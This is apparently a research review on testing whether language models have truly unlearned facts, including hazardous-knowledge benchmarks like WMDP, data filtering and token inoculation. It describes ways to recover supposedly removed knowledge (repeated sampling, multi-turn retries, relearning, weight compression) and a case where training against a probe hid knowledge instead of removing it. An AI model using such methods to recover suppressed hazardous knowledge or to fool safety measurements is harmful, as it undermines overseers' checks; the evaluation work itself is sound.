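The simplest behavioral test is to ask the unlearned model how much the bell weighs. If it answers "412 kilograms", it probably still holds the fact. A wrong answer is harder to interpret. With a rare fact, the model may have been unable to answer even before unlearning, although it could complete the original sentence. With a common fact, it may still give the right answer when the question is worded differently, or work it out from other facts. More sensitive tests reduce these problems but produce more right answers by luck, so the results should be compared with those of a model that never learned the fact.

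### Direct questions and the original wording

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually produced it when given the preceding text from the article, typically about 100 words. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four of their questions about it. The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. The gap between popular and rare facts was only a few percentage points for encoding, but often more than 25 points for recall. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store many rare facts that they can't retrieve.

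The scoring may exaggerate this contrast. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks about popular facts and 80% of tasks about rare ones, and each task is independent of the others:

| | Popular | Rare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Encoded (either of two) | 99% | 96% | 3 points |
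| Known (all four) | 66% | 41% | 25 points |

Some of the difference between encoding and recall could be an artifact, although this effect would be weaker because real tasks about the same fact aren't independent.

A low score on rare facts after unlearning is weak evidence that the model lost them unless the score was high beforehand. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri found that wording had an even larger effect on TOFU than on their facts about invented people. Before any unlearning, a model fine-tuned on one wording of each answer gave the answers an average probability of 0.99 in that wording and 0.12 in a new one. These are probabilities of whole sentences, so part of the drop reflects the many ways to phrase an answer. To test whether a model has lost the bell's weight, an evaluator should therefore also prompt it with the newsletter's original text up to the point where the weight appears.

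Testing only that prompt isn't enough, because unlearning on the newsletter suppresses that same sentence. The model might fail to complete it and still answer a question about the fact. Krishnan and colleagues saw the reverse in models that could still complete biographies after unlearning the answers to questions. Results also depend on whether the model may reason before answering. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models encoded but couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with harder cases such as rare facts. They didn't test unlearned models, but a test that forbids reasoning could easily miss a rare fact that the model still encodes.

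The original model usually answers questions about common knowledge correctly however they are worded, so a wrong answer after unlearning reflects a real change. But the change may affect only some wordings. If unlearning had a 90% chance of blocking each of 20 wordings, independently, there would be an 88% chance that at least one still got the correct answer.

### Repeated sampling

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that answers wrongly once may answer correctly the next time. If it gives the right answer with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in $n$ attempts is

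$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model recalls a fact in 1% of its answers to a prompt, an evaluator has about a 10% chance of seeing the fact at least once in 10 attempts and about a 95% chance in 300. An evaluator who gets no right answer in 300 attempts can therefore be fairly confident that the recall rate for that prompt is below 1%.

Repeated sampling can also produce facts that the model never learned. Suppose a model that never saw the newsletter guesses a village bell's weight at random from 500 plausible values. It will give the correct weight, 412, at least once in 300 attempts about 45% of the time. One right answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact survived unlearning, and the evaluator has to compare how often the unlearned model gives the right answer with how often that model does.

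An attacker who doesn't know the weight will find it harder to identify the correct answer. If the unlearned model outputs "412" on 1% of attempts and divides the rest equally among the other weights, then in 300 attempts "412" will appear about three times, and about 11 wrong weights will also appear at least three times. If the weight were common knowledge, the attacker could look it up.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ attempts. On TOFU, an answer scored 1 if it implied the correct one and 0 otherwise:

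| Model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The retrained model had never seen these invented authors, so its score of 0.622 must come from guesses and lenient scoring. NPO's 0.745 looks like almost complete failure to unlearn only if we don't subtract that baseline. NPO retained 31% of the gap between the retrained and original models with one attempt and 47% with 128, so repeated sampling revealed extra knowledge, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

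A model's correct answer can be a lucky guess even when it is an exact number. One news article reported that a bus route to Hel in Poland was changing its number from 666 to 669. A model retrained without the article still produced "669" in at least one of 64 answers to a question that mentioned the old number.

RULE, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. Its scores are excellent under the removal standard but far too low under the retraining standard, because a model never trained on text about these authors would guess right much more often.

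### Recognizing the right answer

A model that can't produce an answer may still recognize it, as Krishnan and colleagues found with a true-or-false test on frequent facts. In the same experiments, unlearning also made the model worse at answering open questions on unrelated subjects, but didn't lower its scores on two tests that compare the probabilities of given options. Some wrong answers to direct questions may therefore reflect general damage to question answering rather than loss of the fact.

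For a rare fact, it is more informative to compare the right answer with many wrong ones. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define a model's knowledge of a question $q$ as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}[s(q,a) > s(q,\tilde a)].$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and $s$ is a score such as the model's probability for the answer. If the model scores 412 above 450 of 500 other weights, $K_q$ is 0.9. A model that was not trained on the newsletter would by chance reach 0.9 about 10% of the time, so for a single fact only a rank very near the top is strong evidence of knowledge. For the capital of France, the choice of wrong answers matters more. A model may rank Paris above London only because it associates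 Paris with France, so Lyon and Marseille make a better test.

Multiple-choice tests can also give false reassurance, because a model that always picks the same letter scores about 25% on four-option questions, whatever it knows. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, studied models that had fallen to about that level on questions from the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP. When a model answered wrongly, they removed that option and let it try again, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time. On the second try, a Llama model unlearned by gradient ascent chose correctly 68% of the time, and one unlearned by NPO did so 60% of the time. A model unlearned by RMU scored 37%, close to chance, but it also responded less to correction in general.

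### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can fail every question about a fact and still retain other facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines *deep unlearning* as removing a fact so that nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain. In one example, the target fact is that Wyatt is Camila's child. If the model still holds that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, the target can still be deduced under the paper's rules. Deep unlearning has to remove at least one of those two facts as well.

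For each target, they look for minimal sets of facts to remove, $U^*$. Removing all of a minimal set blocks every deduction of the target, and removing only part of it doesn't. If a method removes the facts $U$, its recall is the largest share of any minimal set that it covers:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*}\frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model keeps.

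Wu, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships, then used four methods to unlearn 55 of the relationships one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little damage. Deep unlearning, which also removes enough other facts to prevent the model from deducing the target, was much harder because a single target can require removing more than ten facts. The best average accuracy any method reached with a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, meaning the model lost nearly a quarter of what it should have kept.

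Even a recall of 0.8 is a lenient threshold. A removal that blocked every deduction would contain a complete minimal set and have a recall of 1, so at any lower value the target fact can still be deduced from what remains. The model doesn't have to make the deduction itself, because a user could ask for the two remaining facts and combine them. The researchers found only a sample of the minimal sets, so true recall may be higher than measured in some cases.

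Deep unlearning matters for any fact a model could infer, whether common, like the capital of France, or rare, like the product of 4,871 and 3,206. It requires nothing extra for the bell's weight, which a model could not infer. Deep unlearning is a goal only under the removal standard.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearned models with indirect questions about facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. They scored forgetting by how far accuracy fell relative to the original model. For one Llama model unlearned with a task vector, the score was 64% on questions that chain two facts together, but only 28% on questions that reason backward from something false. Other methods were weak on different kinds of questions, so no single kind is enough to test forgetting.

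The answers to these questions can also be easier to guess than the fact being tested. One example asks on which continent a man called Louis Joseph held citizenship, when the model is supposed to forget that he was a French citizen. There are few continents to choose from, and the right answer, "Europe", doesn't reveal that he was French.

### Reading internal activity

Repeated sampling can miss knowledge that a model never expresses. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize right answers from a model's internal activations and tested it on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. These models hadn't undergone unlearning, so failure to produce an answer even in a very large sample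 doesn't prove that a model has lost it.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, applied a related method to 398 models unlearned on TOFU. They asked about the forgotten authors without naming them, kept the questions on which a model didn't produce the name, and translated its middle layers into words. The access rate $A$ is the share of those questions on which part of the name appeared among the ten strongest words. They then placed each unlearned model between the retrained model and the original:

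$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

If the three rates were 30%, 10% and 50%, the score would be 0.5. The access rate was higher than the retrained model's in 85% of the unlearned models, and the difference was statistically significant in 73%. The median score was 1.00 for one form of refusal training, 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO, so that form of refusal training had left the names as accessible as before.

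The score predicted how quickly and how fully a model would recover under further training, but not which facts would return. This is a serious limitation for rare facts, because a developer who wants to remove a single measurement needs to know whether that measurement would return. The main analysis also checks for an author's name, which could remain accessible after the model has lost a particular detail about them.

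For common knowledge, it is hard to find a suitable model for comparison. "Paris" will probably appear in the middle layers whenever a question concerns France, even in a model that no longer connects the city with the word "capital". To measure how much "Paris" appears in a model that never learned the fact, a developer would need to remove the fact from thousands of documents and train a model on the rest.

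Developers can't safely train a model to lower its access score. When Song and colleagues did so, the score fell but more knowledge returned after further training, so the training had apparently made the knowledge harder to detect with this test.

### Relearning and compression

Relearning tests can detect traces of knowledge that a model's current answers don't reveal. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made a capable model behave like one that had never been exposed to the capability, yet it recovered the capability faster than the unexposed model. A model that matches a retrained model's answers may therefore still hold more of the knowledge in its weights.

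Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn relearning speed into a single number for image models. At each step of the new training, they take the model's error on the forget set minus the error of a fully trained model, then add up the differences:

$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[\Phi_t-\Phi^*\right].$$

Suppose an unlearned model and a model that never saw the data both start with an excess error of 0.9. The first model's error then falls to 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the delay, which is the sum of all four errors, is 1.3. The second model's error falls to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for a delay of 2.4. The shorter delay indicates that the unlearned model kept something useful. The delay also tends to be longer if unlearning simply raised the starting error, yet Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as better without limit. Under the retraining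 standard, the target is the delay of the model that never saw the data.

Results also depend on how much retraining the test allows. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) criticizes an earlier comparison that used the same number of passes through every dataset, so the model received more updates from larger datasets. Recovery didn't rise steadily with further training, and the ranking of two datasets by recovery changed after only two steps. A comparison of rare and common facts would therefore need to use the same number of updates for both and measure recovery at several points.

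Relearning tests are easier to interpret for rare facts in one respect. Training on other subjects can't teach a model the bell's weight, so if the model then answers "412" more often than a model never trained on the newsletter, some trace of the fact survived unlearning. If "Paris" returns after training on other facts about France, the model may have inferred it from those facts. Training on the newsletter would teach any model the weight, so the evaluator would have to test whether the model relearns it faster than it learns a new, equally arbitrary weight.

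Compression can bring back unlearned knowledge without new training. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, and if unlearning changed a weight only slightly, rounding may undo the change. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that existing methods typically changed weights by amounts 47 to 828 times smaller than the rounding steps. For methods that had achieved meaningful forgetting, accuracy on the forgotten material rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points after compression. Most of the methods that survived compression had hardly changed the model.

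Qian and colleagues instead counted how many suppressed answers returned. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compression restored 86% of them after gradient ascent and 82% after NPO. It restored only 4% after PALU, a method that targets the opening words of an answer, but PALU also halved the model's score on a reasoning benchmark. Compression doesn't always reverse gradient ascent, however. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a 6-billion-parameter model in which compression didn't restore the forgotten knowledge.

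These relearning and compression studies compare methods and models rather than rare and common facts. TOFU can't provide that comparison either, because every fact appears equally often in its standard training data. If removing a rare fact takes smaller changes to the weights than removing a common one, compression might reverse the removal more easily. An experiment could test this by planting canaries different numbers of times.

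### Reading recall and membership together

The table below combines the results of behavioral tests and membership inference. The rare fact is the bell's weight, and its text is the parish newsletter. The common fact is the capital of France, and its text is one almanac page. "Recalled" means the unlearned model gives the answer in at least one behavioral test, and "detected" means the membership inference attack classifies the text as training data.

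| Fact | Recall | Membership | What the results support | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Fails | Not detected | Removal, if both tests succeeded before unlearning; otherwise very little | Both tests on the original model, then a relearning test |
| Rare | Fails | Detected | Some influence of the newsletter remains, perhaps without the weight | The newsletter's own wording as a prompt, and the rank of 412 among other weights |
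| Rare | Succeeds | Not detected | The weight survived although the wording faded, or the model guessed | The rate of right answers from a model that never saw the newsletter |
| Rare | Succeeds | Detected | Unlearning probably failed under both standards | The same comparison, to rule out a guess and a false detection |
| Common | Fails | Not detected | Unlearning suppressed the answer, and perhaps too much for a request to delete one page | New wordings, indirect questions and a relearning test |
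| Common | Fails | Detected | Unlearning suppressed the answer, while the page or similar text remains familiar | Indirect questions, and the attack on similar pages the model never saw |
| Common | Succeeds | Not detected | The expected result of deleting one page, but a failure to remove the fact | A model retrained without the page |
| Common | Succeeds | Detected | The fact remains, but the page's own influence is uncertain | The attack on a model retrained without the page |

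## The evidence on hazardous knowledge itself

None of the studies discussed here specifically tests unlearning on rare dangerous details. The studies of hazardous knowledge select it by subject, and none counts how many training documents state each dangerous fact. The evidence about rarity therefore comes from phone numbers, capital cities and invented biographies, while the evidence about hazardous knowledge comes mostly from WMDP, a benchmark designed to exclude the most sensitive details.

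### What WMDP measures

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports that 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues couldn't publish the knowledge they most wanted models to lose because it would help attackers, so they asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or is a component of it. For a safe, such questions might cover how combination locks work and which tools locksmiths use, but not the combination itself.

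Li and colleagues dropped every question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against export controls. The remaining questions mostly cover published expert knowledge. Li and colleagues say a low-skilled person could find some of the biology topics through routine online sources, and many of the cybersecurity questions concern widely used tools. The set could still include a measurement that appears in a single obscure paper, but the review should have removed any operational detail that experts thought dangerous.

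Ordinary models also know much of this material. *ICCU* notes that the material overlaps substantially with pretraining data, so researchers can make a model unlearn it without first fine-tuning the model on it. Before unlearning, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly. Since models seldom recall a fact they have read only once, most of those right answers probably came from facts that many documents state, or from guessing.

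A model can beat random choice on WMDP without knowing the answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random choice. They also set aside the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 of the 1,273.

In the benchmark's best-known result, Zephyr scored 31.2% on biology after unlearning with RMU, well below what someone who knew no biology could get by picking the longest answer. A model that had never read the dangerous papers would probably still pick up on such cues, so RMU seems to have disrupted how Zephyr handles the whole subject instead of removing particular facts. Consistent with this, Zephyr's overall score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its accuracy on the virology and computer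 security parts dropped sharply.

Li and colleagues ran one test on more dangerous knowledge, using 122 biology questions that they had removed as sensitive. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the published questions, both before and after RMU. They take this as evidence that WMDP is a reasonable proxy, which seems fair for sensitive knowledge in general. But the experts removed these questions for being dangerous, not for being rare, and Zephyr's accuracy before unlearning suggests that many of the answers weren't rare. If the sensitive facts had appeared far less often in its training data, Zephyr should have done worse on them. This is only weak evidence that dangerous facts aren't always rare, because 122 questions leave a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points and the same guessing strategies may work on both sets.

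### Choosing what to forget

Before a model can be made to unlearn a dangerous detail, someone has to choose the texts for the forget set. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* using harmless material: the lyrics of 4,616 hit songs and the text of 50 books. The task was to stop a model from reproducing 50 of these works word for word without affecting the others.

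Even finding the relevant text was hard. One collection of training data contained pieces of the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents. They also turned up in a computer program and a sandwich review. About a fifth of one new song matched text in a collection that predated the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. So a detail may appear elsewhere even when one document looks like its only source.

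Jha and colleagues built forget sets by running a keyword search of a pretraining collection for text that matched the requested works. As a check, they also built forget sets directly from the passages they would later test. They counted a 100-character passage as reproducible if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it when given the preceding 100 characters. The table shows the average drop in the number of reproducible passages across three models.

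| Method | Searched texts: requested works | Searched texts: other works | Exact passages: requested works | Exact passages: other works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | 100% | 84.9% |
| UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | 100% | 84.1% |
| RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | 67.5% | 66.1% |

No combination of forget set and unlearning method was selective. Whenever a method suppressed most of the requested text, it also suppressed most of the other works, even when the forget set contained exactly the right passages, so incomplete searching can't be the only problem. The same texts found by searching also gave 10.5% suppression with one method and 98.2% with another, so a poor result doesn't show that the forget set was poor.

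These works are at the common end of the scale, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a text with one source would be easier to remove cleanly. A complete forget set for the village bell is a single newsletter, which helps if the developer knows the newsletter exists. Jha and colleagues had the full text of every work they wanted to suppress. A developer worried about dangerous details may have only a subject to search for, and the search will find the much-discussed facts more easily than a number in a scanned table.

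Suppressing a text is also different from removing its facts. After UNDIAL had suppressed all the requested passages and most of the others, accuracy on questions about the works' contents fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which is a small drop unless accuracy was already low. Jha and colleagues wanted the models to keep these facts, since a request to stop reproducing lyrics doesn't cover what the song is about. With a hazardous paper, unlearning that left the facts in place would have failed.

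### Separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge

A forget set on a dangerous subject contains a lot of ordinary science, and hazardous and ordinary knowledge are hard to tell apart inside a model. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) mapped a 14-billion-parameter model's internal activations on WMDP biology questions and on virology exam questions. The region that held 90% of the WMDP questions also held 43% of the virology questions. The same entanglement made typical photographs hard to unlearn.

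Lee and colleagues respond by leaving the dangerous knowledge in the model. Their method, token inoculation, puts a special marker before hazardous sentences during further training. The model then learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker comes before the answer and to refuse the same questions when it doesn't. The company running the model never gives users the marker. The table compares this method with others on the same model. "Usable detail" is the share of free-form answers to WMDP questions in which at least one of three AI judges found procedures, quantities or similar specifics.

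| Method | WMDP biology, multiple choice | General exams | Usable detail in free-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 45.0% |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 6.9% |
| Refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 3.5% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 13.8% |
| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% | 16.9% |

RMU scores about as well as random guessing on multiple-choice questions, which would normally count as complete removal. But on the 142 questions where the right answer would be usable, 38.7% of RMU's free-form answers still contained usable detail, compared with 88.7% for the original model and 8.5% for token inoculation. Many of those answers were wrong, and the judges checked only whether they contained specifics, not whether the specifics were true, so the 38.7% figure may overstate the danger. Still, a wrong answer can be close enough to use. A crane operator could rely on a model's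 figure of 415 kilograms for the bell's weight even though it is slightly off.

Token inoculation fails the removal standard by design, and Lee and colleagues intend it only for models that a company runs on its own servers. It may also miss rare details, because it marks a sentence if the sentence's overall meaning lies close enough to a direction derived from two groups of keywords. It might not mark a sentence that gives only a temperature and a duration, although that sentence could be the most sensitive one in the paper.

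Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect useful knowledge with a geometric constraint. The method first records a model's activations on harmless questions from the dangerous field and finds the directions $V$ that account for most of them, typically 95%. It then removes those directions from every change $\Delta W$ that unlearning makes to a layer's weights:

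$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top}).$$

If an activation $h$ lies entirely within the protected directions, then $VV^{\top}h = h$ and the change has no effect on it. This is true whether the question is harmless or dangerous, so a hazardous detail that the layer represents with the same directions as ordinary chemistry would also be protected.

The results suggest that something like this happens. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of hazardous requests that the model complied with fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and it still complied with every matched harmless request. But its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model toward refusing and doesn't erase the facts. In an IBM model, the WMDP score fell more, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but the general exam score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.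 Ronchetti also reports that the Qwen model didn't recover during a relearning test, but its WMDP score had dropped so little that there was hardly anything to recover.

### Removing data before training

Developers can remove hazardous documents before training, which avoids having to separate hazardous knowledge from other knowledge inside the model. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology. They used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then dropped every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, including some that were not hazardous, because they chose to remove too much rather than too little. When a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training, the share removed from that stage fell from 9.36% to 4.96%.

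"Deep Ignorance" describes several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, some with text about hazardous biology filtered out. On biology questions without listed options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities didn't suffer. The filtered models also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. That is more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand.

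A filtered model comes close to meeting the retraining standard, so it shows how a model performs when it never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking led to lower scores on multiple-choice questions, but filtering led to lower scores when no options were listed. We would expect this if a model that never learned a subject can still guess well from a list of options. A multiple-choice score below the filtered model's therefore isn't evidence of more thorough forgetting.

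What happens to rare details depends on the filter's mistakes. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the documents that state a dangerous fact, and misses the others independently of one another:

| Documents stating the fact | Documents missed, on average | Chance that the filter misses at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, filters should work best on rare facts. Even if one got through, a model would have only one chance to learn it and would probably not retain it.

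The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a keyword filter will tend to miss the same kinds of document every time, such as old papers with outdated terms or tables with few words. If a detail appears only in such a document, the chance of missing it could be close to 100%. The experiment can't measure how often this happens, because the filter's keywords came from the same collection of papers that Li and colleagues used to write the questions. A detail from outside that collection could pass through the filter without affecting the score.

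Filtering also can't stop a model from using a document in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. A web search can supply such a passage for widely published knowledge. Filtering may offer more protection for a rare detail, because an attacker who doesn't already have the source would first have to find it.

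The experiment is less reassuring about details that a model could infer. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so their models were far weaker than the leading ones. Their filter left general science largely in place, and a much more capable model might use that science to work out a step described in a document it never saw.

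A recent commercial release suggests how much a capable model can do without the removed data. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to let anyone download the model by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%.

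Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still kept 83% of the improvement over K3. One explanation is that hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase. Another is that the material was removed too late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so whatever K3 had learned about cyberattacks in pretraining was presumably still there. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start. The two cases also measure different things, since exploiting a software flaw is a skill and WMDP mostly tests facts, and neither shows what happened to any single rare detail.

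### Whether rarity and danger go together

The case for worrying most about rare details is that a model's common knowledge adds little to what an attacker can already look up. If a thousand web pages explain how combination locks work, a model that also explains it makes little difference. A model that reveals the combination of a particular safe would help an attacker more, since the combination is hard to find elsewhere and takes almost no skill to use.

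But a fact can be rare because nobody has any use for it, like the weight of the bell. And even a useful secret may be worth little if someone can find it by trial and error. If there are $n$ equally plausible values and each trial costs $c$, finding the right one costs on average

$$\frac{n+1}{2}\,c.$$

The protection gained by removing a detail depends on how long the detail takes to rediscover, which can't be measured by counting the documents that contain it. Suppose a lock's combination and a bell founder's alloy recipe each appear in only one document, and both are deleted. If the lock has 10,000 possible combinations and each attempt takes five seconds, opening it takes about seven hours on average. If there are only 20 plausible mixtures for the alloy but each trial casting takes a month, finding the right one takes ten and a half months on average.

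A detail may also be useless to someone who can't carry out the rest of the work. Suppose casting the bell takes nine other steps. A novice who manages each step half the time will complete all nine about 0.2% of the time, even with the recipe. An expert who manages each step 95% of the time will succeed 63% of the time. On this view, the main obstacle for most people is a lack of common skills, so unlearning should target those skills. Li and colleagues similarly note that a model with a high score on their benchmark may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

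Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows such a gap between knowledge and skill. Four models that anyone can download scored between 61.4% and 70.5% on WMDP cybersecurity questions. None fully broke into any of ten practice computers, even though testers described each machine's weaknesses and supplied the result of any step a model failed.

That gap has been closing. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the strongest American models got to 28.5. If a model's help raised the novice bell founder's success at each step from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing all nine steps would rise from 0.2% to 39%. The recipe would then be worth protecting from novices as well as experts.

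More capable models also make some secrets easier to rediscover. A model that can test software thousands of times an hour may find a flaw even if a developer has deleted the only description of it. It can't speed up a casting that takes a month to cool, though it might narrow 20 candidate alloys to three. The case for unlearning a rare detail is therefore strongest when the detail is arbitrary, each attempt to rediscover it is slow or expensive, and many people could carry out the other steps.
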